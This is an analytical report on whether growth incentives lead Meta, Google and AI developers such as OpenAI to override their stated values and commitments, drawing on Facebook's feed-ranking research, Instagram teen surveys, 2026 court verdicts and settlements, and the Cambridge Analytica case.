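# Whether growth incentives at large technology firms override their stated values, and how far AI developers' commitments can be trusted

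## The argument, and what would count as evidence for it

Large technology companies say they pursue more than profit. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, says it cares about its users' well-being. Google went public in 2004 under the motto "Don't be evil". OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit with the mission of making artificial general intelligence (AI systems generally smarter than humans) benefit everyone. Critics reply that such companies choose growth whenever it conflicts with their stated goals. Some add that AI developers will do the same, so the public should discount their promises.

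In this report, a *stated value* is a goal that a company says it pursues, such as user well-being or safety, without promising any particular action. A *commitment* is a public statement that the company will or will not do something specific enough for others to check. A *growth incentive* is any reward, to a company or its staff, for more users, more use, more revenue or a larger market share. *Engagement* is use of a product as measured by time spent, clicks, comments, return visits or approval ratings. An *override* is a company's decision to choose growth over a stated value, knowing that the two conflicted.

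With those terms the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Investors and markets reward technology firms for growth.
2. Some of the goals that these firms state in public conflict with growth.
3. When the two conflict, growth wins.
4. AI developers face the same rewards.
5. So the commitments of AI developers deserve little weight.

### Who holds the premises, and who rejects them

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, by the business scholar Shoshana Zuboff, dates the pressure at Google to 2001. Until then, on her account, Google used its records of people's searches only to improve search, so the value users created went back to them. After the dot-com crash, investors wanted revenue, and Google began using the same records to match advertisements to users. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2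 billion in 2004. Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who has written a history of the advertising business, similarly told the broadcaster KQED that an insistent demand for growth makes online advertising ever heavier, and that this demand has no natural limit.

The companies first object to the second premise. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, wrote to his staff in October 2021 that the moral, business and product incentives "all point in the opposite direction" from harm. In the letter, which a mailing list preserves as *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, he argued that Facebook makes its money from advertisers, who do not want their ads beside angry content. That is a fair point about angry content but a weaker one about time spent, since an app can keep a teenager up past midnight with videos that no advertiser minds. CIPPIC, a Canadian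 internet-law clinic, accepts that the interests of users and advertising-funded firms overlap to some extent, but thinks the overlap is shallow. Such a firm treats its users well enough to stop them leaving, while its revenue grows from improving what it sells to advertisers. Anthropic, an AI developer, agrees in *Claude is a space to think*, a post explaining why it keeps ads out of its chatbot Claude. It concedes that ads would reward longer and more frequent conversations, when the most useful conversation may be a short one.

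Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave the third premise its best-known wording. In *Statement of Frances Haugen*, Haugen (2021) told a United States Senate subcommittee that Facebook repeatedly faced conflicts between its profits and its users' safety, and "consistently resolved those conflicts in favor of its own profits". Zuckerberg called this untrue. He wrote that Facebook once changed its News Feed to show more posts from friends and fewer viral videos, knowing that people would spend less time on the site. If his account of that decision is right, Facebook did not always put profit first, but it may still have usually done so. Meta's own trials, in which it measured well-being against time spent, are better evidence than either person's statement.

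Haugen and Zuboff also disagree about why growth prevails over stated values. Zuboff writes of "economic imperatives" and "laws of motion" that compel any firm in the business. Haugen describes deliberate choices by Facebook's leaders and insists the problems are solvable. If Zuboff is right, an AI developer that enters the same business will end up behaving the same way whoever runs it. On Haugen's view, the developer's behavior depends a good deal on who makes the decisions and what they are held accountable for.

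Two former OpenAI directors provide the main testimony for the fourth premise. Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, wrote that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI, it would have been OpenAI, where a nonprofit board kept control of the for-profit arm to protect the mission. They concluded from their time on that board that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over its move into advertising, directly compares the company to Facebook. She expects the first ads in ChatGPT to follow OpenAI's published principles but thinks later ones may not, because the company is building an engine with "strong incentives to override its own rules" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't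 trust her former employer*). Wu extends his own argument to AI in an interview with Cox (2025), *How Corporations Trap Us Inside 'Convenience Cocoons'*, saying that platforms profit when people do not leave and that emotional attachment to an AI is an obvious way to keep them.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after Toner and McCauley left, reject their predecessors' account of events. In a reply that a commenter quotes under the LessWrong post *OpenAI*, they wrote that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and found that the old board's decision to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This finding weakens the dismissal as an example of safety losing to profit, but it does not affect the general claim about incentives. Other commenters also pointed out that Toner's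 complaint was that Altman had been dishonest with the board, which is not among the concerns WilmerHale ruled out.

Leung (2019), in *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, rejects the premise, arguing that companies are better placed than governments to solve collective problems around AI and have the right incentives to do it. She gave the talk in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so she could not weigh how its commercial success has changed those incentives. Anthropic's position is narrower and easier to check. It accepts what critics say about advertising and says that it has chosen other income. Wu's history gives that position some support. According to the Shorenstein Center's *Tim Wu* (2016), he told an audience that television improved once about half its revenue came from sources other than advertising. A developer that sells subscriptions still has growth incentives,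 such as the reward for releasing a stronger model before its rivals, but they are not the ones Facebook had, so "the same rewards" in premise 4 is too strong.

The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* draws the conclusion in full, and recommends treating OpenAI's claims about its ads with the scepticism that advertising deserves. Hitzig's more careful version is that the promise can be trusted now, but less as the advertising business grows. Toner and McCauley infer that governments must regulate, which would follow even if developers kept most of their promises. There is also a gap between premises 3 and 5. Premise 3 concerns stated values, which are loose enough that a company can neglect them without anyone being able to say exactly when it did. A commitment specifies an act, so a breach is easier to prove, and a record of neglected values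 need not predict a record of broken commitments.

### Four ways in which growth can win

Economists have worked out one mechanism formally. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over teachers' pay. If a school pays teachers by test scores, opponents of the scheme warned, teachers will drill the basic skills on the test and give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the model, an employee divides attention among several tasks, and the personal cost depends only on the total. Take two tasks that receive attention t₁ and t₂, and an expected wage of

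β + α₁t₁ + α₂t₂,

where β is fixed pay and α₁ and α₂ are the bonuses per unit of attention. An hour costs the employee the same wherever it goes, so someone who looks only to pay puts every hour into the task with the larger bonus. If nobody can measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and any bonus on the first leaves the second with nothing. An employer who values both may therefore do better to pay a fixed wage and no bonus at all.

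The same reasoning applies to a product team, with time spent in an app in place of test scores and users' well-being in place of curiosity. The employer in the model wants both tasks done. A company's leaders can therefore mean what they say about well-being, reward staff for engagement because they can measure it, and see well-being decline without ever deciding against it. Holmstrom and Milgrom propose giving easily measured tasks to one employee and the rest to another. Outsiders can look for a similar division by checking whether the people who guard safety or well-being have separate jobs and whether their pay depends on growth figures.

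A promise can also be sincere when a company makes it and become expensive to keep later. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, once wrote that search engines funded by advertising would always be biased. Google then turned to advertising because it was losing money, and its founders believed that the form they chose, AdWords, improved the product and bothered nobody. Wu thinks they were right at the beginning. But he says the demands of the business kept growing, and Google increasingly blurred the line between ads and ordinary results. This could have happened without anyone lying. A LessWrong post of February 2026, *Ads, Incentives, and Destiny*, compares OpenAI's advertising policy with Google's early one, describes both as thoughtful, and predicts that OpenAI's will gradually weaken as Google's did.

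A firm that holds back can lose business to its competitors. Wu's example is American television in the 1950s, when three networks depended on advertising and advertisers paid for ratings. About 70 million people watched *I Love Lucy* on Monday nights, and networks that broadcast against it lost money. Serious programmes such as Edward R. Murrow's *See It Now* disappeared because their ratings were too low, and network heads faced the same financial pressure whether or not they admired Murrow.

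Lastly, daily practice can depart from a formal policy that remains in force. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal authority over the company. Yet Toner said in a podcast interview, summarised in the post *OpenAI*, that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Taylor and Summers reply that ChatGPT was then a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Even the post's writer, a harsh critic of Altman, considers the failure to tell the board a process failure that was minor on its own. Still, it shows how a board can have full legal authority but lack the information it needs to use it.

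### When a firm that weighs only money keeps its word

Imagine a firm with no scruples and good accountants. It keeps a promise when

G ≤ p × L + R.

The firm gains G by breaking the promise. The chance that someone proves the breach is p, L is the sanction that follows proof (a fine, damages or a lost licence), and R is the value of the customers and staff the firm loses. The firm breaks the promise only when G exceeds the average cost of doing so, p × L + R. R is not multiplied by p because customers and employees can leave on suspicion, before a court has proof of a breach. All the amounts must cover the same period, and a firm that expects to be in business for decades should count decades of lost business.

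Much of the dispute is about the size of these terms. Wu's account of Google describes G rising year after year. Haugen's complaint that "only Facebook gets to look under the hood" is about p, the chance that anyone proves misconduct. An exit agreement that makes former staff afraid to speak also lowers p. Fortune (2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher who left OpenAI, gave up his equity to stay free of the company's exit agreement. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that the provision allowing it should never have existed. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* argues that when AI companies govern themselves, only reputation enforces the rules, which amounts to setting L at zero and relying on R. Zuckerberg's point about advertisers is a claim that R is large.

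The condition also helps show which cases are evidence about a company's motives. If G is smaller than p × L + R, the unscrupulous firm would keep its promise too, so keeping it reveals almost nothing. If a company keeps its word when G is clearly larger than p × L + R, that counts against premise 3, unless the company misjudged these quantities. A broken promise fits the unscrupulous firm only if G was larger than p × L + R. Real companies seldom do this calculation in one place, and managers in different departments may estimate G very differently, so the condition is a benchmark rather than a description of how companies decide.

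### Override, and other ways to fall short

Only some failures are overrides. Suppose a video app promises to send no notifications to users under 18 after ten at night. Its managers then see trial results showing that late notifications bring teenagers back more often but reduce their sleep, and they switch the notifications on. This is an override because the managers knew about both effects and chose more return visits over teenagers' sleep.

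Suppose instead that a programmer mishandles time zones and the app wakes teenagers in Lisbon. The company has broken its commitment by an honest mistake, and its response on finding out is better evidence of its values than the mistake itself. If it discovers the fault, sees that usage has gone up and leaves the fault in place, it has let growth override its commitment.

Changed circumstances are harder to judge. A new law might require the app to pass on emergency alerts at any hour, an exception that has nothing to do with growth. But companies also describe a rival's success as a changed circumstance, when the only change may be that the promise has become more expensive to keep. It helps to ask whether the harm the promise guarded against has become smaller, and whether the company announced the change before acting on it or after others had noticed.

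Vague promises are also hard to test. If the app had promised only to "respect teenagers' rest", no notification would clearly break that promise. OpenAI's statements about advertising include both specific and vague ones. Hitzig's essay in DT Next, *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, lists the company's principles that ads will be clearly labelled, appear at the bottom of answers and not influence responses. Anyone with a phone can check the first two, but checking the third takes access to the system or careful outside testing. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* reports that an OpenAI executive told an advertising conference the company would protect consumer trust even at the expense of revenue. This sounds firm, but it is a stated value because she named no act that would count as a breach.

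Proving that growth incentives overrode a firm's stated values therefore requires evidence of what people knew and when. A bad outcome is not enough, nor is a profitable one. The best evidence is a document from before the decision that set out the conflict between growth and those values for the decision-makers. Testimony from insiders is the next best, though many of them left because of disputes with the firm, which may have biased their accounts.

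### Two biases in the record

The public sees only a selection of such documents. They come mainly from firms that have been sued, and occasionally from leaks. Lawyers then choose which pages to show, and a plaintiff's lawyer has no reason to show a memo in which a manager took the safer course. Whistleblowers select too. Zuckerberg complained of this kind of selection in the case of Facebook's research on teenagers. He wrote that in 11 of the 12 areas on a slide the press had singled out, more of the girls who struggled with a problem said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. He was also selecting, from research that outsiders could not examine in full.

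He also argued that if a company's own research is used against it, other companies learn that it is "safer not to look at all". That point holds whatever one thinks of his motives. A firm that never studied its effects on users has no damaging study to disclose, so its clean record may reflect good conduct or only a failure to look. Comparisons between companies that have faced years of litigation and companies that have not will tend to make the second group look better than it is.

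The other bias is that reporters rarely cover promises that companies keep. Even a long list of broken promises therefore can't show how often companies break them, because nobody has counted the ones they kept. If Hitzig is right that OpenAI's first ads will follow its principles, few people will read about it. Companies do publicise their own restraint, as Anthropic did with its post on advertising, but they do so when they announce it, before they have had to give up much to keep the promise. To find out whether they kept it once that became harder, someone has to check years later, including in cases where nobody has complained.

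## Facebook and Instagram: user well-being against time spent

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced the News Feed change that he later cited against Haugen. His product teams had been trying to show people relevant content in News Feed, the ranked list of posts that users see when they open Facebook. They now had to encourage "meaningful social interactions", above all conversations with friends and family. He gave well-being as the reason, citing research which suggested that people benefit from talking with those they care about but not from passively watching videos. He also warned that time spent on Facebook, and some measures of engagement, would probably fall.

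The promise was a stated value rather than a commitment, since no outsider could check whether an interaction was meaningful. The warning about time was more concrete, and later that month Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook had reduced use by roughly 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes for each of its roughly 1.4 billion daily users. Facebook did this by showing fewer viral videos in the last quarter of 2017, before the new ranking took effect, so the figure doesn't measure what the new ranking did. The cut is still one of the better pieces of evidence on Meta's side.

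Facebook also had a commercial reason to want more conversation. Before Haugen left the company in 2021, she copied thousands of pages of internal documents, which the Wall Street Journal drew on that September. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, its reporters Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz wrote that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using the site. By this account, Facebook gave up some idle viewing to protect the posting and replying that bring people back. Zuckerberg may well have wanted to improve users' well-being too, and at first the two goals were compatible.

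### How the ranking score worked

For each post that a user might see, Facebook's software estimated how likely the user was to respond in various ways, and each kind of response carried points. Hagey and Horwitz reported that a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. Multipliers then adjusted the total according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. In simplified form,

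score = m × [P(like) + 5 × P(reaction) + 5 × P(plain reshare) + 30 × P(significant comment)],

where each P is the estimated probability of that response and m is the multiplier for the relationship.

Suppose a friend posts a holiday photo and a complaint about immigration. The photo has a 20 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a significant comment, so it scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The complaint has a 5 percent chance of each, so it scores 0.05 + 1.5 = 1.55 and appears far higher in the feed. A furious comment earned the same 30 points as a kind one. This is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, since Facebook could measure comments but not the quality of the conversation.

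### What Facebook's researchers found, and which fixes it adopted

Publishers and politicians noticed the effect quickly. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in 2018 that the new ranking was rewarding his site's most divisive posts. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 percent negative. Facebook's own researchers wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares", though that pattern doesn't show how much of it the 2018 change caused. Still, the people who gave these warnings had no obvious reason to invent them, and the warnings reached managers who could act.

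One proposed fix was for the software to stop giving extra credit to posts that seemed likely to spread through chains of reshares. Tests indicated that this reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for posts about politics and health in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then proposed applying it more widely. According to her notes of a meeting that April, Zuckerberg did not want to apply the change broadly, and the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI [meaningful social interactions] impact".

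Critics treat this memo as proof that the company put growth first. The memo, written at the time, does record a known conflict and a decision. But MSI was also the company's chosen measure of the value Zuckerberg had promised to serve, so he could have believed he was protecting conversations between friends. By 2020, however, his researchers had told the company that MSI tracked that value badly.

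A second experiment gives clearer evidence of an override, because the competing measure was how much people used Facebook. Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel described it in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (New York Times, November 2020). Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and engineers trained a model to predict the answers. When the feed ranked the predicted bad posts lower, people saw fewer of them but also opened Facebook less often. Managers knew about both effects and chose a weaker version that did not reduce visits. It kept part of the improvement but left more of the objectionable posts in place.

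Improving users' feeds does not always reduce engagement. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Washington Post, October 2021) that Facebook had given all emoji reactions five times the weight of a like. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook lowered the weight of the angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity did not change. They had put up with a worse feed longer than necessary. A company that fears any loss of engagement can reject or delay changes that would not cause one.

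Facebook responded to the reporting by saying that political division in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed and that a ranking change could not be the source of it. A large experiment gives this some support. During the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, switched a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the apps. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. After three months their political attitudes had hardly changed. The result weakens the claim that ranking polarises people, at least over one campaign season, but it doesn't show that ranking by predicted responses gives people what they want.

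Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested that second claim on Twitter, where they could work without the company's help. For each of about 800 users, they collected the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had picked and the tweets the user would have seen in chronological order, then asked the user about both. They had registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards. Among political tweets, 62 percent of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, against 52 percent in the chronological feed, and 46 percent attacked the other political side, against 38 percent. Users said that such tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose.

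Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted. The feed became less angry and less hostile, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Designers who stopped targeting engagement would therefore still face hard choices about well-being. The study covers Twitter in early 2023, so it shows a flaw in the general method of ranking by engagement, but it doesn't show that Facebook's version had that flaw to the same degree.

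### Instagram's research on teenagers

Haugen's documents also included slides on how teenagers experience Instagram. The best-known sentence, from a 2019 presentation, was "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The Wall Street Journal published it in September 2021, and Meta released two of the presentations with its own annotations two weeks later.

The research combined small group discussions with surveys. One survey covered about 2,500 teenagers in the United States and Britain, and another covered more than 22,000 Instagram users of all ages in six countries. Respondents to the larger survey reported whether they had recently struggled with any of a dozen problems, such as loneliness, anxiety or dissatisfaction with their bodies. Those who had then said whether Instagram made the problem better, made it worse or made no difference. Among teenage girls with body-image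 problems, 32 percent said Instagram made the problem worse, about a fifth said it made it better, and nearly half said it made no difference.

Meta's main objection, that the "one in three" figure covers only girls who already felt bad about their bodies, is correct. The most alarming figure also covers only a subgroup. Among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13 percent in Britain and 6 percent in the United States traced those thoughts to Instagram. Meta calculated that this was about 1 percent of all the teenagers surveyed. That share is much smaller, but Instagram has a very large number of teenage users.

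None of these figures can show what Instagram causes, because the surveys had no comparison group of similar teenagers who didn't use the app, and people are poor judges of why they feel as they do. A girl may blame Instagram for a mood that began at school, or fail to notice an effect that built up over two years. Many users reported harm when the researchers asked about it, which is a reason to run a proper experiment.

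In a 2020 project called Mercury, Meta had people stop using Facebook for a week, and they reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. Its spokesman said that the method was flawed. That objection has some merit, because people who know they have quit an app may report feeling better simply because they expect to, but Meta could have repeated the study with a better method. An outside trial had also already found a small benefit. In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and the group's reported well-being rose by about 0.09 of a standard deviation on average. Neither trial was about teenagers on Instagram.

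Jurors later heard about both the research and Meta's public statements. The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026) describes two witnesses at the states' trial in August. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021, testified that young users had harmful experiences at rates well above those the company disclosed. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had publicly promoted "Take a Break", a feature that reminds people to stop scrolling. The states confronted him with an internal document showing that 1.8 percent of teenagers used it. With so few users, the feature can't have improved teenagers' sleep or reduced Meta's traffic by much. Meta may have been sincere in offering it, but the company told parents little about how well it worked by continuing to promote it without giving the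 figure.

### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a suit by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. The jury set damages at $6 million and held Meta responsible for 70 percent and YouTube for 30 percent. The judge denied motions for a new trial in June, so the companies can overturn the verdict only on appeal. Meta says teenagers' mental health has many causes and can't be attributed to a single app. Google says YouTube is a streaming service, not a social network.

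A jury that finds a company negligent has decided that, more likely than not, the company failed to take reasonable care and this failure was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. Other juries may decide differently about other plaintiffs, and no jury can decide how the apps affect teenagers in general. A company can also be negligent through carelessness, without growth incentives overriding its stated values. To award punitive damages in California, a jury must also find malice, oppression or fraud on clear and convincing evidence, which is much closer to finding such an override.

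New Mexico's case bears more directly on what Meta told the public. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, alleged that Meta put profits above children's safety, that its platforms were a "breeding ground" for people who prey on children, and that it hid what it knew about addiction and other harms. TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* reports that Meta was found liable and faced an order to pay up to $375 million. Meta responded that it works hard to keep people safe, is clear about how difficult it is to find and remove bad actors, and would keep defending itself. New Mexico later won another $567 million, for a total of $942 million.

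Torrez stayed out of the national settlement that followed. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports his complaint that the settlement lacks protections his state had already won at trial. Torrez has an interest in presenting his own result as the better one, but the sums support him. The settlement guarantees about $525 million to New Jersey, which has more than four times as many people as New Mexico.

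### The settlement of August 2026

The states' case against Meta reached trial in Oakland in August 2026, almost three years after they filed it. They alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook children, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 in breach of a federal privacy law. The two sides announced a deal on 26 August, in the second week of the trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the judgment the same day, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication that reviewed the court documents, although some early reports describe the deal as awaiting approval.

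Reports of the settlement's size range from $16.7 billion to $18 billion because they count different payments. The table lists the components that PPC Land found in the settlement and its exhibits.

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed annual installments | $11.66 billion |
| Ten installments that depend on Meta's rivals | $5.02 billion |
| Subtotal in the main payment schedule | $16.68 billion |
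| Earlier complaints about Facebook data shared with third parties | $0.46 billion |
| States' investigation and court costs | $0.075 billion |
| Maximum without Texas | $17.21 billion |

The states announced "up to $17.1 billion", which is the table's total without the states' costs. The $18 billion figure comes from Meta's announcement to investors (Meta, 2026). Meta counts 52 attorneys general, including Texas's, while the main schedule covers 51 jurisdictions. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, and JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) also reaches about $18 billion by adding Texas to the $17.1 billion. Subtracting the $16.68 billion schedule from Meta's total gives a closer match, since it leaves about $1.3 billion, a plausible amount for Texas. This suggests that Meta left out the two smaller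 payments. None of these figures includes the $25 billion privacy judgment against Meta in a separate case.

Only about $12.7 billion of Meta's total is guaranteed. Spread over ten years, that averages under $1.3 billion a year, less than 1 percent of the company's 2025 revenue, which PBS puts at $201 billion. A better comparison is with what Meta earns from young users. Amanda Raffoul and colleagues estimated in 2023 that Instagram took in about $4 billion in a single year from advertising to Americans aged 13 to 17. Most of that income didn't depend on the disputed features, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the features earned Meta more than they cost it. But the guaranteed sum might not have deterred an unscrupulous firm in 2018, which would have discounted it for delay and for the chance of never being caught. The four states at trial had asked for roughly $200 billion, according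 to AEI, a think tank in Washington, and a sanction on that scale would have changed such a firm's calculation.

The product rules may cost Meta more than the money does. By default, for users under 18 in the participating states and territories, Meta must:

- stop access after two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limit;
- switch off most push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and mute them during school hours;
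- interrupt use at 60 and 90 minutes a day, and show a notice after any 15 minutes without a break;
- hide counts of likes and reactions, and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

Meta must also let teenagers turn off autoplay and choose a chronological feed that shows only accounts they follow. It has a year to introduce age checks with measured error rates. If it uses a commercial age-checking product, that product must misclassify no more than 3 percent of 13-to-15-year-olds as adults. If an owner's age is still unchecked after 14 days, their account gets the teenage settings, whatever birthday they entered.

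Messaging and videos of 22 minutes or longer do not count towards the two hours, so a teenager who has used up the allowance can keep watching those videos, though Meta may not point this out to them. The important difference from "Take a Break" is that the limit applies to everyone until a parent acts. The main changes are due between late December 2026 and late February 2027, so it is too early to know how they will affect sleep or revenue.

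Meta supports the rules but says they will work only if its competitors adopt them, since teenagers kept off one app move to another. Under the settlement, if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept equivalent limits, Meta's daily limit drops to one hour per app and two hours in total, its night block lengthens to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and both last ten years instead of five. Rivals above a certain level of profit would also have to make matching payments before Meta owes its conditional $5 billion. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) describes these terms as a cushion against losing users to rivals that don't join. Meta has since publicly urged YouTube and TikTok to sign up. Doing so would cost them billions, while Meta risks very little by asking and keeps the $5 billion if they refuse. The terms could also extend to newcomers, but the list of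 these excludes products that are mainly AI chatbots, where teenagers may also spend the time they save.

The agreement does not establish that the allegations were true. Meta denies them and admits no wrongdoing, and with few exceptions other courts may not use the document as evidence. The testimony and internal documents from the trial are better evidence than the size of the payment, because a company may settle even a weak case to avoid risking a far larger loss, and states may settle a strong one to avoid years of trials and appeals. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that the deal does not end the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts. More evidence may come out in those cases. EPIC, a privacy group, also wants restrictions on the data practices that it believes drive the harm.

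Two of the terms address the gap between what Meta said publicly and what it knew. An independent auditor will check compliance every year for five years, with broad access to company information and the right to speak to the attorneys general. The court has also forbidden Meta to make false or misleading statements about its safety features. The National Law Review notes that the states can enforce that ban directly, without first proving a new violation of consumer law. If Instagram again promotes a safety tool that hardly any teenagers use, the auditor can request the usage figures and the states can take them to a judge.

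## Meta's promises to protect users' data and keep out fraud

In September 2026, jurors in Santa Fe, New Mexico, decided whether each of 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives had misled people. The state had sued in 2021 over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. A verdict on specific statements is better evidence of whether a company's statements can be trusted than a general finding of negligence, because anyone can compare each statement with what the company did.

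### How Cambridge Analytica obtained the data

From 2007, Facebook let developers who built quizzes and games on its platform collect information about the people who installed these apps and about those people's friends. The friends had not installed the apps and usually did not know their information was being collected. The access attracted developers, and their apps gave people more to do on Facebook, so the policy served growth.

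In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used this access to collect data for Cambridge Analytica, a British firm that profiled voters and later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. About 270,000 people took his personality quiz, and Facebook eventually estimated that he had obtained data on up to 87 million profiles. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing the data on, but Facebook had allowed him to run the quiz app, as The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* notes.

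Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper report in December 2015. It removed the app and obtained assurances that Kogan and the firm had deleted the data, but it did not tell the affected users until April 2018, after new reports that copies still existed. By then, apps could no longer collect data about users' friends, as Kogan's had. Facebook had announced that restriction in April 2014 but gave existing apps another year.

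### The order Facebook was already under

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, accused Facebook of telling users they could restrict information to their friends while letting the friends' apps collect it. Facebook settled without admitting this. It paid no fine but accepted a 20-year order forbidding it to misrepresent how much control users had over their information. The order became final in 2012, two years before Kogan's quiz.

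The FTC alleged in July 2019 that Facebook had broken the order, partly by continuing the same practice. According to its complaint, Facebook had warned users on its privacy settings page that friends could share their information with apps, then removed the warning about four months after the order became final. The agency also alleged that Facebook enforced its privacy rules on developers unevenly, depending partly on whether it profited from them. If this last allegation is true, Facebook's financial incentives overrode its stated values, because revenue influenced how it treated known violations.

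Facebook settled again, so no court tested either charge. It paid $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, and Zuckerberg had to start personally certifying the company's compliance. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal because they thought it too lenient. A separate suit by users ended in a $725 million settlement. *Meta says its $725 million lawsuit settlement ends Cambridge Analytica scandal* (Rosenblatt, 2023) reported that Meta expected this agreement to end New Mexico's suit as well.

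### Four promises and the evidence against them

The suit survived, and the jury found 26 of the 29 statements misleading. One promise at issue was Zuckerberg's assurance in a 2010 Washington Post article that "You have control over how your information is shared." Judge Francis Mathew wrote that the promise of control "was false", according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Ordered To Pay New Mexico $25 Billion For Deceiving Users* (2026). The plainest evidence is that a post shared only with friends was still available to the apps those friends used. The judge also quoted a private email in which Zuckerberg discussed introducing a privacy change: "Give them a chance to change their privacy settings but obviously don't ..." (Hendricks, *'No corporation is too powerful'*, 2026). A single line from an email can mislead, but this one is hard to reconcile with a wish to put users in control.

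The same article promised, "We do not and never will sell any of your information to anyone." The Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* reports that the jury found Meta had misled people about selling data. This finding is more open to dispute, because Meta denies selling data and the state's case depended on treating developers' access as a sale. Emails that a British parliamentary committee published in 2018 give the state's view some support. In one from 2013, a Facebook employee proposed requiring apps to spend at least $250,000 a year on advertising to keep their access to data. Facebook replied that the emails were a misleading selection and that it had never sold anyone's data.

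In March 2018, after the scandal broke, Zuckerberg made a publicly checkable promise that Facebook would investigate apps that had collected large amounts of data, ban developers who had misused it, "and tell everyone affected by those apps". Facebook carried out part of this, suspending tens of thousands of apps by September 2019. But according to the order that Hendricks describes, it notified users of just two apps out of thousands, although apps tied to misuse had involved the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans. The court found that Facebook had deliberately withheld the notices. This is the clearest broken commitment in the case. The notices would have cost little to send, but each one would have given a user a reason to trust Facebook less.

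Facebook also said it applied its content rules equally. In *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*, Hendrix (2026) reports that the state's lawyer questioned Zuckerberg about "cross-check", a list of politicians, celebrities and other prominent users who received special review. Jeff Horwitz had described the programme in the Wall Street Journal in 2021. It covered at least 5.8 million users, and a 2019 internal review had concluded, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly."

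The jury sided with Facebook on three statements, which KANW's *New Mexico jury overwhelmingly sides with state* (2026) lists. They concerned:

- removing graphic violence and fake COVID cures;
- using fact-checkers against misinformation;
- removing posts that promoted hate crimes or terrorism, a promise from the time of the 2017 attack in Charlottesville.

These exceptions suggest that the jurors weighed each statement separately and did not simply punish an unpopular company. They show only that the state failed to prove the three statements misleading, not that the statements were true.

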